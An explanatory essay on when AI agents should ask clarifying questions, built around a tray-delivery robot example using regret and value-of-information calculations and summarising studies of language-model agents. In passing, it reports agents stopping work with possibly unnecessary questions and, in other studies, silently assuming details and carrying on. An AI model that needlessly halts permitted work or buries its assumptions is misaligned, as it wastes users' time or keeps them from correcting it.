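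Suppose the tray robot has three equally likely values of k after hearing the nurse's words: 1,000, 2,500 and 8,000. Here k is the number of seconds worth adding to a trip to avoid one spill. The *regret* of a route is how much worse it is than the best route for the true k. If k is 8,000, route C totals 110 + 0.02 × 8,000 = 270 seconds and route D, the best route, totals 240, so C has a regret of 30 seconds.

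| Route | Regret if k = 1,000 | If k = 2,500 | If k = 8,000 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 s | 100 s | 460 s | 193.3 s | 460 s |
| B | 0 s | 20 s | 160 s | 60 s | 160 s |
| C | 10 s | 0 s | 30 s | 13.3 s | 30 s |
| D | 50 s | 25 s | 0 s | 25 s | 50 s |
| E | 125 s | 92.5 s | 40 s | 85.8 s | 125 s |

C is the best guess because it has the lowest average regret. It also has the lowest worst-case regret, though one option won't always have both. If k were almost certainly 1,000, B would have the lowest average regret, but C would still have the lowest worst-case regret.

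If the nurse told the robot the exact k, the robot's regret would drop to zero, so an exact answer is worth 13.3 seconds per trip. If the interruption bothers the nurse as much as a 20-second wait, the robot should take C without asking when there is only one trip. For two trips with the same kind of tray, the answer is worth 26.7 seconds, so the robot should ask.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give language-model agents the same rule:

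net value of a question = expected value of acting after the answer − value of acting now − cost of asking

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value. Dong and colleagues tested this rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping, and flight choices taken from the booking game described earlier. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the alternatives were tuned for each task. In one game, when the penalty for asking was very high, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. The rule relies on a language model to estimate the value of an answer, and in that game the estimates were presumably too high.

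### When a mistake can't be undone

If the tray might hold irreplaceable samples, the highest of the three values rises from 8,000 to 80,000. The best guess becomes E, with an average regret of 72.5 seconds, so a 20-second question is worth asking even for one trip. The robot is no less certain than before, since it still has three equally likely values, so a rule of asking whenever confidence falls below a threshold would treat the two trays alike.

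Answers can also be wrong. With the original three values, suppose the nurse's answer is right 80% of the time and the errors are split evenly between the other two values. The answer is then worth 5.8 seconds per trip instead of 13.3, so a 20-second question is worth asking only if the answer will be used for at least four trips. If the nurse says 1,000, the robot should still take C, because there is a 10% chance that k is 8,000, in which case B would have a regret of 160 seconds.

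If the nurse will correct the robot, it may not need to ask first. It could take C, report what it did, and let the nurse adjust its choice for later trips. If reading the report and replying takes the nurse 5 seconds, the total is 13.3 + 5 = 18.3 seconds, slightly less than the 20 seconds for asking first. With the irreplaceable samples, the total would be 77.5 seconds, and the correction might come after the robot had dropped them.

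*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds such corrections into the calculation. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model list what the user might want, then simulate how the user would respond to a question and to an action. In a test with a small Llama model and ambiguous factual questions, letting the simulated user correct wrong answers made REVOIR ask less, and it needed fewer replies from the user overall. REVOIR also asked less than every other method in the comparison.

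In a second test, an agent cooked in a simulated house for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had example users to learn from, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44%. REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about six points better than an agent that always asked, so asking more questions doesn't guarantee a better result.

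Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort didn't produce the same judgement about when to ask. Without REVOIR, the model asked very few questions at any setting above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that such models use the extra effort to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether they need more information.

### Which question to ask

*Active preference learning* chooses each question based on the answers so far, usually by picking the comparison that should reduce uncertainty most. With three equally likely values of k, the robot needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information to identify the right one. The table compares some questions it could ask, assuming that the nurse answers the comparisons correctly and that 70% of nurses with the lowest k, 80% with the middle k and 90% with the highest k would call care "very important".

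| Question | What it tests | Information | Value per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B or C?" | whether k exceeds 1,500 | 0.92 bits | 5 s |
| "C or D?" | whether k exceeds 5,000 | 0.92 bits | 10 s |
| "D or E?" | whether k exceeds 16,000 | none | none |
| "How important is care?" | no particular value of k | 0.03 bits | none |

Neither question has any value. The robot should take C however the nurse answers "How important is care?", and it already has the answer to "D or E?"

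"B or C?" and "C or D?" provide the same amount of information, but the second is worth twice as much because it settles whether k is 8,000, the value at which C does worst. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a similar difference when they changed REVOIR to choose questions by information alone. With GPT-5.4-mini, the changed version was about as accurate on the factual questions but asked more of them. A question can also provide a lot of information about something that doesn't matter, such as which way the nurse likes cup handles to face.

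When nobody can say how likely each value of k is, the robot can use *minimax regret*, which picks the route with the smallest worst-case regret. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes the worst case as the one an adversary would pick from all the preferences the user might still have. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) uses minimax regret to choose questions. Its method asks about whichever number could most reduce the gap between the current choice and the adversary's, and stops when the remaining regret is acceptable or further questions would take too much effort.

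For the tray, the current choice is C and the adversary would set k to 8,000, where D is best. Asking "C or D?" cuts the worst-case regret from 30 seconds to at most 10, while asking "B or C?" could leave it at 25. Both approaches therefore recommend asking "C or D?" They would differ if there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that the samples were irreplaceable, because minimax regret does not depend on how unlikely that is. *UCP-Networks* (2013) calls the rule reasonable when no probabilities are available, but a robot that has even rough probabilities should use them.

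The nurse also has to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) examines questions about incomplete bug reports. Users could plausibly answer questions about things they had seen, such as the web address in an error message, but not questions about a program's internal state. "What chance of a spill would you accept?" is probably a bad question for the same reason. Most nurses could say how long a spill takes to clean up, which gives the robot a first estimate of k.

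### Letting a language model do the asking

Two studies with human participants helped establish this approach for language models. In one, Li, Tamkin and colleagues' *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes and then predicted their later judgements. The study tested this method, called generative active task elicitation (GATE), on three subjects: which news articles people would read, which email addresses a program should accept, and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The model asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for people to judge.

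Across 388 participants, most versions of GATE predicted people's judgements better than a prompt the participants wrote. The version that asked yes-or-no questions did better in every subject, though the difference for the loaf of bread could have been due to chance. Participants rated answering the questions as no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less. This is one reply to the objection that questions annoy users, since writing out a full set of preferences is also work. But the participants had agreed to spend five minutes on their preferences, and the nurse may not have time for that during a round.

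GPT-4 chose its own questions in GATE. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave that job to a separate program. In their system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles that might matter to a reader. The program keeps a large set of possible weights on those features, finds the comparison with the highest expected information, and has GPT-4 put it into words. It allows for mistakes by assuming

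probability of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + exp(value of Y − value of X))

People are then least reliable when the options are nearly equal. For the tray, suppose that one unit of value equals 20 seconds. A nurse whose k is 8,000 would choose D over C 82% of the time, and a nurse whose k is 2,500 would choose C 78% of the time. Asking "C or D?" is then worth 4.7 seconds per trip instead of 10.

With about 40 people in each condition, OPEN predicted people's article preferences more accurately than GPT-4 did from the same answers. It also learned more from its own comparisons than from ones GPT-4 had chosen. When Handa and colleagues asked people to rank the ten features by importance, the rankings predicted people's choices poorly. This is further evidence that "How important is care?" is the wrong question. Decision analysts avoid it for the same reason, and their swing and trade-off questions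 ask about amounts instead. GPT-4 is now old, and current models may choose questions better without the extra program.

### How often agents ask and whether it helps

Agents differ greatly in how readily they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave three models office tasks with a detail missing and a tool for asking about it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work, and Sonnet's came 50% of the way through.

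That is often too late. In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing detail themselves at fixed points. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. The first two rows come from a tool-use benchmark and the last from a software-repair benchmark.

| Missing detail | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
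| The goal | 40% | 78% | 39% | 80% |
| Which data to use | 33% | 46% | 25% | 57% |
| A constraint | 56% | 81% | 68% | 81% |

Learning the goal 30% of the way through raised success only to 50%. Gulati and colleagues explain this by *commitment*, the share of the work so far that depends on the missing detail. If 40% of the actions so far depend on it, at most 60% of the answer's original value remains. They conclude in the abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but the results in the constraint row contradict this. The samples are small, and the models are several releases behind those of late 2026.

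"Careful" is usually a constraint or a preference about how to do the job, not part of the goal, so studies of missing goals may overstate how much it would help to ask what the user means by it. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying a missing or ambiguous goal would raise the share of tasks completed by 15.4 percentage points. Clarifying constraints raises completion by an estimated 1.2 points and compliance with the constraints by 4.5 points.

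Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found a similar pattern in agents that search the web and write long reports. Removing a question's scope or technical terms clearly harmed the reports, while removing the user's preferences usually harmed them less. But these measures may miss some of the harm. If a robot takes B when the nurse wanted D, a score for completed deliveries would not reflect the mistake, because the tray was still delivered.

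The agents that Wen and colleagues tested usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than the others in three of four conditions. This may be because agents tend to notice the most serious gaps, so it doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. But if an assumption appears only at the top of a finished report, the user can't correct it before the agent does the work.

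When agents do get answers, the gains can be large. *LHAW (2026)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% of a set of underspecified tasks when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could. On a set of software tasks, asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 22 percentage points to 91%, but Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 79%.

An agent that asks often can still be poor at judging when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trains an agent that asks for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judges whether to ask in 84% of cases, counting both vague and complete instructions. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how accurately they made that judgement.

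The number of questions also matters. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that removing details from software reports cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Asking more questions often didn't help, and sometimes hurt by adding irrelevant material to the agent's instructions. They trained a small model to ask only about details that matter and that users can supply. It matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

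The robot also gains by stopping early. Suppose it has three trips to make and each question counts as a 20-second loss. Asking "C or D?" is worth 30 seconds over the three trips, so the robot should ask. If the nurse answers "C", asking "B or C?" would be worth only another 15 seconds, less than the loss from asking, so the robot should stop there. Most people probably find a second interruption more annoying than the first, which would strengthen the case for stopping. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question and admit that this is a simplification.

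Nearly all of this recent evidence comes from simulated users, who answer promptly and never lose patience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers real use of Claude Code, where the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that some of these questions may have been unnecessary and that the agent may have stopped at the wrong moments. Nobody seems to have measured how much time such questions take at work or how much they try people's patience, so the 20 seconds in the tray example is a placeholder that a designer would have to replace.

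### Users who work out their answer when asked

A deeper objection to asking is that the nurse may have no k to report. Psychologists call a preference *constructed* when a person forms it while answering, so a different question might have produced a different preference. If the nurse has never thought about how much weight to give a spill, asking "C or D?" may create the preference it was meant to measure.

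Li and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing the judgements of people whom GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had written a prompt, and found no shift. This is weak evidence against construction, because changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out in a comparison between groups, and writing a prompt also makes people think about what they want. Some people did contradict themselves. One wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one that ended in ".edu".

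A constructed answer can still be useful. A nurse who stops to think about mopping the floor and pouring new drinks may arrive at a better k than a hurried "be careful" implies. The robot can help by mentioning what a spill would involve and by asking only about routes it could actually take, which excludes the basement.

The robot can also check how much the wording matters. Suppose the nurse's answer to one question implies a k of 1,000 and the answer to another implies 8,000. The robot has no good reason to average them as if they were two measurements of the same quantity. But C has a regret of at most 30 seconds anywhere between those values, so the robot can take C without deciding which answer reflects the nurse's real preference. If the possible choices had very different consequences, the robot would do better to show the nurse the two conflicting answers.

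### Numbers beside the words

Instead of asking, the robot can say how it has understood the request: "I take 'fast and careful' to mean under two minutes, with at most a 2% chance of a spill." Only C meets both conditions. A nurse who expected the tray within a minute can then object before the robot leaves.

The best evidence for putting numbers beside words comes from climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" to mean a probability above 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that the public interprets such phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. They then tried a *verbal-numerical* format, which gives the range next to the phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In a study of 25 samples from 24 countries, the added numbers brought readers' interpretations closer to the official definitions. Fordham University,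 where Budescu works, reports that the numbers also increased agreement between countries and languages, and that the format suits both readers who prefer words and those who prefer numbers.

Showing people the numbers helped but did not remove the problem. Verma, Howgego and Padma report on the news site SciDev.Net that only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions even when they could see the figures. Budescu attributes this to people letting their own beliefs about the events influence their answers. Similarly, a nurse who saw the robot drop a tray last week may hear "at most 2%" and think of a higher risk. The experiments concerned forecasts, so they did not test whether people would notice a number that misstates their own wishes.

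Stated numbers can also suggest more precision than the robot has. If its 2% comes from two spills in 100 trips, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, which covers B, C, D and E. It would be more honest for the robot to say "two spills in the last hundred trips" than "at most 2%", and the user would probably find it easier to picture. Similarly, a robot that says "I'm treating a spill as a 42-minute delay" makes its guess of 2,500 for k sound like a measurement.

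It is better for the robot to reply with a range, such as "a spill seems to matter as much as a delay of between 15 minutes and two hours", because going back to words alone would hide the uncertainty without reducing it. Budescu has proposed something similar for climate reports, where authors could give a narrower range than the standard one when their data justify it. The robot can also say what would change its choice: "I'd take the slower route if a spill would be worse for you than a delay of about 80 minutes." This threshold is the switch from C to D at 5,000 seconds, and the nurse can respond to it without knowing k exactly.

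The two limits alone don't set an exchange rate, so if someone blocks route C tomorrow, the robot can't determine whether to take B or D.

### Options, pauses and reports

The robot can also offer a few routes from the Pareto frontier and let the nurse choose. Coding agents already do this. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes one in which the agent pauses and offers options to find out how the user wants to work.

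The options offered determine what the agent can learn. If the robot offers A, C and E, the nurse will choose C for any k between about 830 and 8,700. All three of the robot's candidate values lie in that range, so it learns nothing from the answer. If it offers B, C and D, each candidate leads to a different choice, and the answer is worth the full 13.3 seconds per trip. A menu also lets the nurse choose a route that no weighted sum would select, such as the 100-second route F with its 3% risk. But three sets of figures take longer to read than one question.

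An agent can delay its question until the answer affects what it does next. If all five routes start along the same corridor, the robot can set off at once and ask before they divide. A coding agent can prepare a change and ask before publishing it. In Anthropic's analysis of nearly a million tool calls by agents using its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, which suggests that few actions need a question first. But Gulati and colleagues' results show that waiting for an irreversible step has limits. An agent can waste most of its work on a wrong goal without taking any irreversible action, so it should settle the goal before it starts.

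Experienced users seem to prefer interrupting an agent over approving each action in advance. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. An agent that shows its interpretation and continues unless the user objects fits this way of working, as long as the user is watching and has time to object.

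The robot can report the trade-off after the trip: "That took 110 seconds. The 80-second route would have doubled the chance of a spill." If the nurse replies that the faster route would have been fine, the robot learns that k is probably below 1,500. If the nurse says nothing, the robot learns little, because the nurse may be satisfied or may not have read the message. The report is most useful when the nurse can't see what the robot gave up, such as a slightly lower chance of a spill.
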